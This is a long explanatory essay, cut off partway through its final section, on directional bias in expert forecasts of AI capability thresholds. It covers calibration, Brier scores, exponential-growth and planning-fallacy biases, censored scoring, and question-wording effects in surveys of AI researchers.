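# Bias in expert forecasts of AI capability thresholds that cannot be observed directly

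## What is being forecast and what counts as bias

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that people treat as decisive, such as matching human experts at a task or giving a novice dangerous help. Governments, AI companies and research funders plan around such thresholds. Most thresholds can't be measured directly, so these planners ask experts when AI will reach them. Checking whether the experts lean early or late requires comparing their forecasts with outcomes, but for some thresholds it is unclear what reaching them would look like.

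In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers who had published at six leading AI venues when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions excluded tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. HLMI's arrival could not be observed directly, and people could dispute the date for years. There is no list of every task, machines that no firm had put to work would count, and someone would have to compare both cost and quality for each task.

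### Three kinds of target

Other forecasts have a much firmer target. The firmest is a score on a named test, which forecasters can soon check against published results. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked panellists to estimate the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 3.4 hours, against 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, the nonprofit that runs the test, published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

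An effect in the world is harder to observe, but an experiment can measure it. The usual example is uplift, the improvement in people's performance that access to AI causes. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy institute RAND, describes one such trial, in which experienced software developers worked 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

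No score or experiment can settle whether AI has reached a general threshold such as HLMI. People must rely on judgement and on proxies, which are measurable things, such as benchmark scores, that stand in for a capability nobody can measure directly. The same LEAP survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Although this definition is careful, nobody could check it occupation by occupation, so the question depends on whether more than half of the panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists.

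Forecasters use "resolution" to mean that an observed outcome settles a question under rules fixed beforehand. In the AGI question, that outcome is an opinion.

Resolution rules also affect the dates that people give. Forecasting platforms need concrete criteria, which, as Sarma and colleagues point out, narrow the capability being forecast. A narrower capability is easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The same review describes a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will exist and the economist is predicting when it will affect the economy. A gap between two forecasts is therefore poor evidence that either one is biased.

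### From a hidden ability to a declared threshold

Social scientists call a quantity like "reasoning ability" a construct: something theoretical that nobody can measure the way one measures height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to AI models and takes the latent factor model as the simplest mathematical treatment. In its basic form, with one ability behind several tests, it looks like this:

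score on test *j* = (weight of the ability in test *j*) × (ability) + (error in test *j*)

The error term includes both the quirks of a particular test and measurement noise. If scores on several tests of one ability correlate with each other more than with scores on tests of other abilities, that is some evidence that the tests measure a real common factor. Averaging the scores then reduces the errors specific to each test, but not any error that all the tests share.

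The time-horizon test is subject to both noise and bias. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little data for setting an upper limit. This uncertainty is mostly noise, which harder tasks would reduce. Lee also notes that the test, like most AI benchmarks, uses well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified answers, whereas much real work has shifting goals and depends on other people. If models do relatively better on tasks like these, every benchmark of this kind overstates their ability at ordinary work, and adding more such benchmarks won't reveal the error.

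Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, distinguishes reliability from validity. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, uses the same terms. A reliable test gives consistent, repeatable results, and a valid one measures the capability it is meant to measure. A test can be very reliable and still measure the wrong thing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that inferring a hidden ability from scores requires a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, as well as test items that sample what the theory describes. It is hard to see what such a theory would be for the ability to do "every task".

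Someone must then judge whether the scores show that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had set a threshold for AI research at the point where AI help doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities, so that two years of progress take one. In August 2026 it reported that its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own AI.

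According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic published a document on 9 November saying that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it told the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The declaration was therefore partly a forecast. Someone who had predicted either July 2026 or November could claim to be right, citing METR's suspicion for July or the filing for November.

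More data might not have settled the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Surveying staff has weaknesses too. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey on model use because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because it is difficult to get calibrated answers from such surveys. If Anthropic's August judgement was wrong, it erred on the late side. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration then under way.

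When a forecast of a threshold is wrong, the forecaster may have misjudged the technology, the test may have measured the model's capability inaccurately, or the people who declared the threshold reached may have done so too early or too late.

### Bias, random error and calibration

The signed error of a date forecast is the forecast year minus the year the event happened. A positive error means the forecaster expected the event later than it happened. Directional bias is an average signed error that differs from zero. Random error is the scatter of individual errors around that average.

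Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Overconfidence is a common failure of calibration, in which the forecaster gives ranges that are too narrow or probabilities too close to 0% or 100%.

The table shows two invented forecasters' 2017 predictions of when the same five events would happen. For each event, each forecaster gave a median year and a range meant to contain the true year with 80% probability.

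| Event | Happened | A's median (80% range) | A's error | B's median (80% range) | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | 2024 (2023–2025) | +3 | 2023 (2019–2029) | +2 |
| 2 | 2022 | 2019 (2018–2020) | −3 | 2025 (2020–2031) | +3 |
| 3 | 2023 | 2023 (2022–2024) | 0 | 2025 (2020–2031) | +2 |
| 4 | 2024 | 2026 (2025–2027) | +2 | 2028 (2025–2034) | +4 |
| 5 | 2025 | 2023 (2022–2024) | −2 | 2029 (2023–2036) | +4 |
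| Average error | | | 0 | | +3 |
| Ranges that held the true year | | | 1 of 5 | | 4 of 5 |

A has no directional bias at all and is badly overconfident, since ranges that should have held the true year four times in five held it once. B's ranges did exactly what B said they would, yet B expected every event too late, by three years on average. (B's calibration is good only for the ranges. Well-calibrated medians should fall after the event about half the time, and B's did so five times out of five.)

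The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors. For A that gives 0 + 5.2 = 5.2, and for B it gives 9 + 0.8 = 9.8. B's error is larger, but subtracting three years from each of B's dates would remove almost all of it, assuming the bias persists. No such adjustment exists for A. If many forecasters resemble A and err independently, their errors mostly cancel in the average, while forecasters like B will agree with one another and still be three years late. This is one reason to be wary of a large survey's precision, which describes how well the survey has captured the average opinion, not whether that opinion is biased.

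Real records are messier than the table. Events that have not happened yet have no error to enter, a gap that statisticians call censoring.

### The Brier score

Many forecasts are probabilities, such as a 20% chance that a model passes some test by a given date. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. If the model passes the test, the 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the model passes.

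A forecaster who gave an 80% chance to an event that did not happen also scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. One of the two forecasters expected too little progress and the other too much, but squaring removes the sign of the error, so their scores are the same. A tournament can therefore rank its forecasters correctly by Brier score without showing whether the field as a whole tended to expect too little progress. Averaging the signed error, probability minus outcome, does show this. Its sign has the opposite meaning from the sign of an error in dates. On a question about whether something will happen by a deadline, a negative average means that the probabilities were too low, so the forecasters tended to expect things too late.

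A forecaster who gives probabilities cannot be both well calibrated and consistently off in one direction, as B is. If events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and the same holds at every other probability, the average signed error must be zero. But a forecaster can also average zero while being very overconfident in both directions.

### Whose forecasts

AI researchers have been surveyed about HLMI more than any other group. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them and cautioned that, although they are experts in AI research, they may lack skill and experience in forecasting. Domain experts are a wider group who know a field relevant to the question, such as economics, biology or security. LEAP's panel includes both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 members, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical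 staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusual accuracy. Most of those in LEAP earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest by doing very well on a public forecasting site. The questions there were largely geopolitical. A small group of other forecasters specialise in AI and are easy to confuse with the other groups. In METR's (2025) pilot survey on the automation of AI research, the "experts" were eight such specialists, surveyed alongside ten superforecasters. Members of the public serve mostly as a point of comparison.

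Experts, superforecasters and the public give different forecasts, but no group is consistently the most optimistic about AI progress. In the 2025 LEAP surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall. By spring 2026, they expected faster progress than experts on two of the main questions. Their median forecast for AGI was 2047, against the experts' 2050, and their median for a model that completes eight-hour software tasks at 80% success was 2028, against 2030. The questions differed between the two years, so this may not be a true reversal, but it is a good reason not to assume that superforecasters are always more conservative. These gaps also don't show which group is more accurate. Sarma and colleagues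 see no empirical basis yet for deciding how much weight to give knowledge of AI relative to forecasting skill in forecasts of AGI.

### The cost of being late and the cost of being early

Forecasting a capability three years too late has very different consequences from forecasting it three years too early. If a dangerous capability arrives before people expect it, the safeguards are not ready. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that this is the usual case, because experts have underestimated AI progress for over a decade, and that this underestimation makes every other AI risk worse. The claim about experts is probably too broad. It relies on forecasts of benchmark scores, which can be checked against known outcomes, and a bias in those forecasts need not extend to forecasts of general thresholds, where the outcomes are unknown.

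Expecting a threshold too early also does harm. Sarma and colleagues list money and attention taken from present problems, compliance costs that favour large incumbents over start-ups, barriers to open-source development, and research that nobody pursues because rules came too soon. These harms are diffuse and slow to appear, so they are easy to underrate next to a vivid disaster. Sarma and colleagues also warn that a planner who always points to the worst case can justify almost any level of precaution. Forecasters who announce a threshold that fails to arrive also lose credibility that they may need for the next warning.

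For dangerous capabilities, Sarma and colleagues favor assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they judge being caught unprepared to be much worse than building the means of evaluation too soon. A planner can choose to risk preparing too soon without believing that the early dates are more likely. This can mislead anyone who studies bias, because a date deliberately set early for safety looks the same in the record as a forecast that was too early by mistake.

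## Why forecasts could lean one way, and how scoring can mislead

Psychologists have documented two errors that could bias AI forecasts in opposite directions. People underestimate exponential growth, which would make them expect a fast-moving technology too late. They also underestimate how long projects take, which would make them expect it too early. Other possible causes could bias forecasts in either direction, but most have weaker evidence. A forecaster with none of these faults can still look biased if someone scores their forecasts before all the events have happened.

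### Causes of late forecasts

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in every period, for example by doubling each year. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

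Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give an example of such a series. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index reaches about 22,000 in 1980. They describe people's answers with a simple model. If the true growth factor is e^b per year, people continue the series as though it were

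α × e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and α is a constant, usually close to 1. For most people β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example, b is 1, so someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 multiplies 148 by 1.22 five times and answers about 400.

Researchers increasingly cite the 1975 study, but Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed". Later experiments, which found the same error by other methods, are better evidence for the bias. In one, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extrapolate scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines precisely and almost without bias, but consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth.

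The size of the error depends a lot on how the question describes the growth. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele told Swiss university students about a disease with 974 cases and asked how many there would be in 30 days (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). The correct answer was about a million. Students who were told that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000, and 90% guessed too low. Students who were told that cases doubled every three days gave a median of 256,000, and 67% guessed too low. When cases grew more slowly, doubling every eight days, the median answer was 15,000 and the correct answer was about 13,000, so the typical underestimate disappeared. When asked afterwards, most of the students thought the others had guessed too low, so knowing about the bias seems to offer little protection.

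Timmers and Wagenaar reduced the error by inverting the series, so that people saw falling numbers. About a quarter of the students then extrapolated correctly. A second group, asked to estimate when the falling series would reach a given level, did even better. Lengthening the series does not help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*.

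People usually quote AI trends as doubling times and ask when AI will reach a level rather than how capable it will be in a given year. Both habits probably make the bias smaller than the 1975 result suggests. AI researchers are also more used to exponential curves than the students in Schonger and Sele's study, which excluded anyone studying mathematics, science or engineering.

A modest error in the growth rate can shift a forecast date by years. Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour today, up from half an hour seven months ago, and will keep doubling every seven months. It will reach 32 hours after five more doublings, or 35 months. A forecaster who assumes half the true growth rate expects this after 70 months. A forecaster who assumes linear growth of half an hour every seven months expects it after 36 years.

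Straight-line thinking can make forecasts too early as well as too late. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes an experiment in which participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, so they were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. A forecaster with the same habit could expect the next small step in AI too early and a distant threshold much too late.

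Expertise reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 laypeople for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). The median expert expected 30,000 British deaths from COVID-19 by the end of the year, and the median layperson 20,000. The official count was 75,346. Experts also gave ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true number of deaths, but only 36% of the ranges contained it.

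The laypeople's other answers fit the exponential explanation rather well. They guessed 250,000 infections, against an estimated 6.4 million, but thought that 40 of every 1,000 infected people in Britain would die, against an estimated 11.8. They underestimated the quantities that had been growing exponentially and overestimated one that had not. This isn't a clean test, because lockdowns and a second wave came between April and December, and someone who understood exponential growth perfectly could have failed to foresee either.

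American experts also guessed too low, but their uncertainty was more realistic. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* covers five surveys from March to May 2020. The experts' combined central estimates for reported deaths in 2020 ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, below the actual count of 336,802. But all five 90% ranges included that count, and on 16 March the experts gave a 45% chance to more than 250,000 deaths. Anyone who scored only the central estimates would have judged these experts too harshly.

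This bias makes AI forecasts late only if AI is improving exponentially. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) assumes that it is, citing a trend of capabilities doubling every seven months, or more than tripling each year. It suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand the exponential function. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disagree in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time-horizon data and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed. They also built a model in which base ability and reasoning ability improve at separate rates, and proved that it implies a slowdown in the near future.

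If Ge and colleagues were right about a slowdown, forecasts from people who underestimate exponential growth might be roughly on time. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, from later in 2026, is evidence against a slowdown. But Ge and colleagues say that they wanted to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They have a point about fragility, because the early part of an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential, and a percentage score, which stops at 100, can't grow exponentially for long.

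Another proposed cause is anchoring, which means starting from a familiar number and adjusting it too little. Someone who starts from what AI can do now and allows too little for the trend will forecast too little change. People's forecasts do fall below rising trends and above falling ones, a habit known as trend damping. Anchoring was the accepted explanation until Harvey and Reimers (2013) tested it against two others in *Trend Damping*.

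In Harvey and Reimers's first experiment, which drew 793 sets of responses, people saw 50 past sales figures on a graph and predicted the next eight. Some of the curves were speeding up and others were slowing down. People guessed too high on curves that were flattening or rising only gently, whereas they would have guessed too low on every rising curve if they had just adjusted too little from the last figure. Forecasts for a given curve also depended on which other curves a person had seen. But in a further experiment, where each person saw only one curve, people still guessed too high on some curves and too low on others, so the mixture of curves could not be the whole explanation either. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people expect the growth rates they are used to, so they damp steeper trends and exaggerate shallower ones.

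Damping a trend, which means expecting its growth to slow, is often sensible. Populations, tumours and the spread of technologies tend to grow quickly and then level off, and Harvey and Reimers cite two large forecasting competitions, with 1,001 and 3,003 real series, in which damping improved statistical forecasts. The habit makes people predict AI thresholds too late only while AI improves faster than the trends that shaped their expectations. If AI progress levelled off sharply, the predicted dates would be too early.

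Flat test scores can also mislead an unbiased forecaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a test on which OpenAI's models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, which led many people to expect that meaningful progress would take years. Extending that trend was reasonable, but newer models then scored far higher.

One reason for such jumps is that developers work to raise their scores on published tests. Once a test becomes well known, companies have a reason to collect training material that resembles it, hire people who can write similar problems, and announce a record. Scores from before that effort are a poor guide to scores after it, and a forecaster who extrapolates from them will predict high scores later than they arrive. This explanation rests on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments with forecasters. Effort aimed at a test can also raise the score faster than it improves performance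 on ordinary work, so a forecaster who assumes the two rise together may expect practical effects too early.

### Causes of early forecasts

The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, even when one knows that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their theses. On average the students expected to take 33.9 days and took 55.5. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days, which was still too early on average. Still, students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. *Backward planning*, a later paper, notes that researchers have since found the bias in many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks.

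The bias reverses direction when people predict for somebody else. In another study by Buehler and colleagues, students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment, and observers who had read about the students predicted when they would finish. The students expected to take 5.5 days, the observers expected 8.5, and the actual average was 6.8. Almost all the students thought about their plans, and few thought about what might go wrong. Observers mentioned possible problems about four times as often. Buehler and colleagues don't expect observers' predictions to always be too late, because observers rely on past performance, which can be better or worse than later performance.

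An AI company predicting its own next model is like the students. Most people who answer surveys about HLMI are closer to the observers, because none of their own projects will produce it alone. A threshold also counts as crossed when the first developer crosses it, so every company could miss its own schedule and the fastest could still cross it before outsiders expected anyone to.

Forecasts could also be biased by who becomes an expert. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, from the research project AI Impacts, argues that a person's timeline depends partly on knowledge and partly on unrelated things such as general optimism. Optimists about AI are more likely to make a career of it, so experts are probably more optimistic than their knowledge alone would make them. AI Impacts thinks this may bias forecasts by decades.

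This is plausible, but its size is hard to establish. Researchers who work specifically on AGI have tended to expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do, and AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* lists selection as only one possible reason. They may be suffering from the planning fallacy, or they may be close enough to the work to see what is coming. The gap between the groups fits all three explanations equally well. A bias of decades also sits awkwardly with the spring 2026 survey described earlier, in which superforecasters, who did not choose a career in AI, expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did. (Not all the experts were AI researchers, so the comparison is a loose one.)

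Predictions that AI will arrive soon are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a hypothetical in which ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. If each prediction is dated to the middle of its decade, all ten average 2050, but the five that are published average 2025, which makes the group look 25 years more optimistic than it is. Surveying everyone who published at certain venues, as Grace and colleagues did, avoids this filter but does not correct for who enters the field.

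Some people also gain from announcing early dates. Buehler and colleagues mention that proponents of large construction projects may deliberately understate the cost and time to win political approval. AI companies need investors and recruits, and a threshold that always seems close helps attract both. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of such predictions, collects statements by company leaders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of a "Moore's Law for everything", referring to the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, treats continued exponential growth as beyond doubt. These statements are weak evidence about motives, because a leader who sincerely expected fast progress would make them too. But a company that must adopt costly safeguards once its models cross a threshold has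 a reason to judge that they haven't crossed it yet.

The last possible source of bias is the habit of judging usefulness from demonstrations. People who prepare demonstrations pick tasks that the system does well. The audience does not see the failed attempts or the time spent setting up the task and checking the result, and may mistake the task for the whole job. Using a tool every day does not necessarily correct this impression. The software developers in the trial described earlier were wrong even about whether AI tools had sped them up or slowed them down.

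The table gives the direction of error that each cause predicts for each kind of target.

| Cause | Score on a named test | Effect in the world, such as uplift | General threshold, such as HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimating exponential growth | Late for time horizons; less so for percentage scores | Late, if the effect grows along with capability | Late, if progress towards it is exponential |
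| Anchoring or trend damping | Late if progress is unusually steep, early if it flattens | Late if progress is unusually steep, early if it flattens | Late if progress is unusually steep, early if it flattens |
| Ignoring that developers optimise for tests | Late | Early, if the forecaster takes scores at face value | Early, if the forecaster takes scores at face value |
| Planning fallacy | Early among developers, possibly late among outsiders | Early among developers, possibly late among outsiders | Early among developers, possibly late among outsiders |
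| Selection of optimists | Early | Early | Early |
| Incentives to promise | Weak, because a check comes soon | Early | Early |
| Judging from demonstrations | Little effect | Early | Early |

More of the causes would make forecasts too early for practical effects and general thresholds than for test scores. This is another reason not to move HLMI dates earlier just because AI reached benchmarks sooner than forecasters predicted.

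### Scoring before every event has happened

Researchers can't tell from psychology which of these causes has the strongest effect, so they have to check past forecasts. But they usually score those forecasts before many of the events have happened, which can make the forecasts look biased in either direction when they aren't.

Suppose forecasters predict year 10 for each of 100 events, and each event is equally likely to arrive in year 5 or year 15 (Example A). Year 10 is the correct average, so the forecasts have no directional bias. In year 8, a reviewer collects all the events that have happened. There are about 50, all from year 5, and each was forecast five years too late. The reviewer's list doesn't yet include the remaining events, which will arrive five years after their forecast date and roughly cancel the error.

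Now suppose that all 100 events will happen in year 10, and that half the forecasts are for year 5 and half are for year 15 (Example B). The errors again average zero. In year 8, none of the events has happened, and the reviewer can check only the year 5 forecasts, all of which were too early. The reviewer can't yet tell that the year 15 forecasts are too late.

Reviews of AI forecasts run both risks. A list of surprising achievements resembles Example A, because abilities that failed to appear seldom make the news, and a list of failed predictions resembles Example B. Until people agree that AGI has arrived, every AGI prediction whose date has passed counts as too early, however good the predictions are as a whole. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, the median forecast on the platform Metaculus in 2020 was that the first general AI system would come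 in 2062. Reviewers cannot show that this date was too early until 2062 has passed.

A forecasting contest that sets its questions and scoring date in advance avoids selecting cases because they turned out to be surprising. The low forecasts in a 2021 benchmark contest are therefore stronger evidence of bias than a list of surprises.

The same problem affected the study of theses. Four of the 37 students still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped keeping records, so the average of 55.5 days leaves them out. Those four had the longest delays, so the true bias was larger than reported. Buehler and colleagues also report that 29.7% of the students (11 of 37) finished by their predicted date. This figure doesn't have the same problem, because the researchers could count the last four students as late without knowing when they finished.

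Reviewers can use the same remedy for AI forecasts. They pick a date, take the probability each forecaster gave to the event happening by then, and compare it with whether the event happened. They do this for every question, including those where the event has not happened. In Example A, a forecaster who understands the odds gives each event a 50% chance of arriving by year 8. Half of the events have arrived by then, so the average signed error is correctly zero.

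The remedy is less complete in Example B. If the forecasters were certain of their dates, half gave a 100% chance of arrival by year 8 and half gave 0%. The average is 50% and nothing has arrived, so the forecasts look too early by 50 percentage points. This is a real error about year 8 but not a general lean, because in year 12 the average is still 50%, everything has arrived, and the forecasts look too late by the same amount.

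| | Scoring only selected cases in year 8 | All questions, "by year 8" | All questions, "by year 12" | Average error once everything has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 5 years too late | 50% forecast, 50% happened | 50% forecast, 50% happened | 0 |
| Example B | At least 3 years too early | 50% forecast, 0% happened | 50% forecast, 100% happened | 0 |

A reviewer should therefore score at several dates where possible, and be wary of a lean that shows up at only one of them.

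Survival analysis offers a way to use the dates themselves. Medical researchers developed these methods for studies that end while some patients are still alive, so that the date of death is missing but the researchers know it lies in the future. For a forecaster who gave a full spread of probabilities over dates, the likelihood of the record is

L = (product of f(tᵢ) over events that have happened) × (product of 1 − F(c) over events that have not)

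Here f(tᵢ) is the probability the forecaster gave to the date event *i* happened, or the probability density if dates are continuous. F(c) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by the scoring date *c*. An event that has not happened by *c* contributes the forecaster's probability that it would happen later. A higher L means a better forecast.

Suppose a reviewer scores forecasts on two events from Example A, one that arrived in year 5 and one that has not arrived by year 8. A sound forecaster, who gives 50% each to year 5 and year 15, has a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A forecaster who leans early, with 80% on year 5 and 20% on year 15, has a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and so does one who leans equally far the other way. The sound forecaster therefore has the highest likelihood. If the reviewer drops the unfinished event, the likelihoods become 0.5 for the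 sound forecaster, 0.8 for the one who leans early and 0.2 for the one who leans late. Ignoring unfinished events therefore rewards forecasters who expect events soonest.

To estimate the bias, the reviewer can shift all the forecasts earlier or later by the same number of years and find the shift that makes the observed outcomes most likely. This works only if forecasters gave probabilities for a range of dates, since a single median year doesn't provide most of the probabilities needed for the calculation. The choice of questions and scoring date must also not depend on the results. If a run of breakthroughs prompts the review, the sample will lean towards events that came early. No scoring method can correct a flawed test of the outcome.

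### Surprises with a common cause

Even a complete record can contain less evidence than it seems to. Suppose forecasters gave each of four advances a 20% chance of happening within a year, and all four happened. If the advances were independent, the forecasts implied a 0.16% chance of this (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the result would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. But if a single cause, such as a new training method, would produce either all four advances or none, the implied chance was 20%, and the result would be much weaker evidence.

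The evidence for bias is much stronger if the advances were independent than if they had a single cause. Suppose the true chance of each advance was 60%, rather than the forecasters' 20%. If the advances were independent, the probability of four successes is about 13% at the higher chance and 0.16% at the forecasters', which favours the higher chance by 81 to 1. If they had a single cause, the probabilities are 60% and 20%, which favours it by only 3 to 1. Correct forecasts should be discounted in the same way. If the new method had not appeared, the forecasters would have looked right four times because of one event.

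Real cases mostly lie between these extremes. If the errors on *n* questions are equally variable and have an average correlation of ρ with each other, the questions are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating the average error. Forty benchmark questions whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth about two. A correlation that high is not far-fetched for benchmarks, because the same few models usually set the records on many of them in the same year.

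The pandemic surveys have this weakness too. All five American surveys asked about the same death toll, so the five ranges that included it count as much less than five separate successes. In the British survey, Recchia and colleagues had no direct count of infections, so they estimated it by dividing deaths by the estimated fatality rate. The outcomes of three of the four questions were therefore linked by arithmetic, and all four questions concerned one pandemic. To show that experts usually guess too low, researchers would need forecasts of other epidemics, not a larger survey about this one. For AI, they would need forecasts from different years, about abilities that depend on different advances.

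## Survey experiments on how questions are worded

Experts can give dates decades apart for nearly the same event, depending on how researchers word the question. The best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (AI Impacts, September 2026) reports the latest results, which were collected in December 2024. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. On a closely related question, about when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098.

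A gap of this kind appeared in all four surveys. The 2023 survey is the most useful to study because its write-up describes the wording experiments in detail and an outside analyst has since reanalyzed the data.

### How the survey works

The survey team invites everyone it can find who published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). The 2016 and 2022 surveys used only two of these, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, authors from those two venues answered much like the whole sample, so the wider invitation list probably made little difference.

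The survey software randomly gives half of the respondents the "fixed-probabilities" format, which asks how many years it will take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half get the "fixed-years" format, which asks for the chance that the event will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure is 40, a mistake in an earlier survey that the team kept so that the surveys would stay comparable. Each respondent keeps the same format throughout.

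Either way, a respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. To turn these into a full forecast, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. If F(t) is the probability that the curve gives to the event happening within t years, the fit picks the two numbers that minimise

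(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

where the p's and t's are the respondent's three pairs. The researchers then averaged the curves of all N respondents:

aggregate(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) ÷ N

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It is not an average of dates given by respondents, half of whom gave no date.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

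In the 2023 survey, respondents were randomly assigned to one of two question formats. The fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. The question was otherwise the same. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers, and the effect is visible there, so it doesn't come from the curve fitting. The median answer to when HLMI would have a 50% chance was 20 years. The median answer for the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years.

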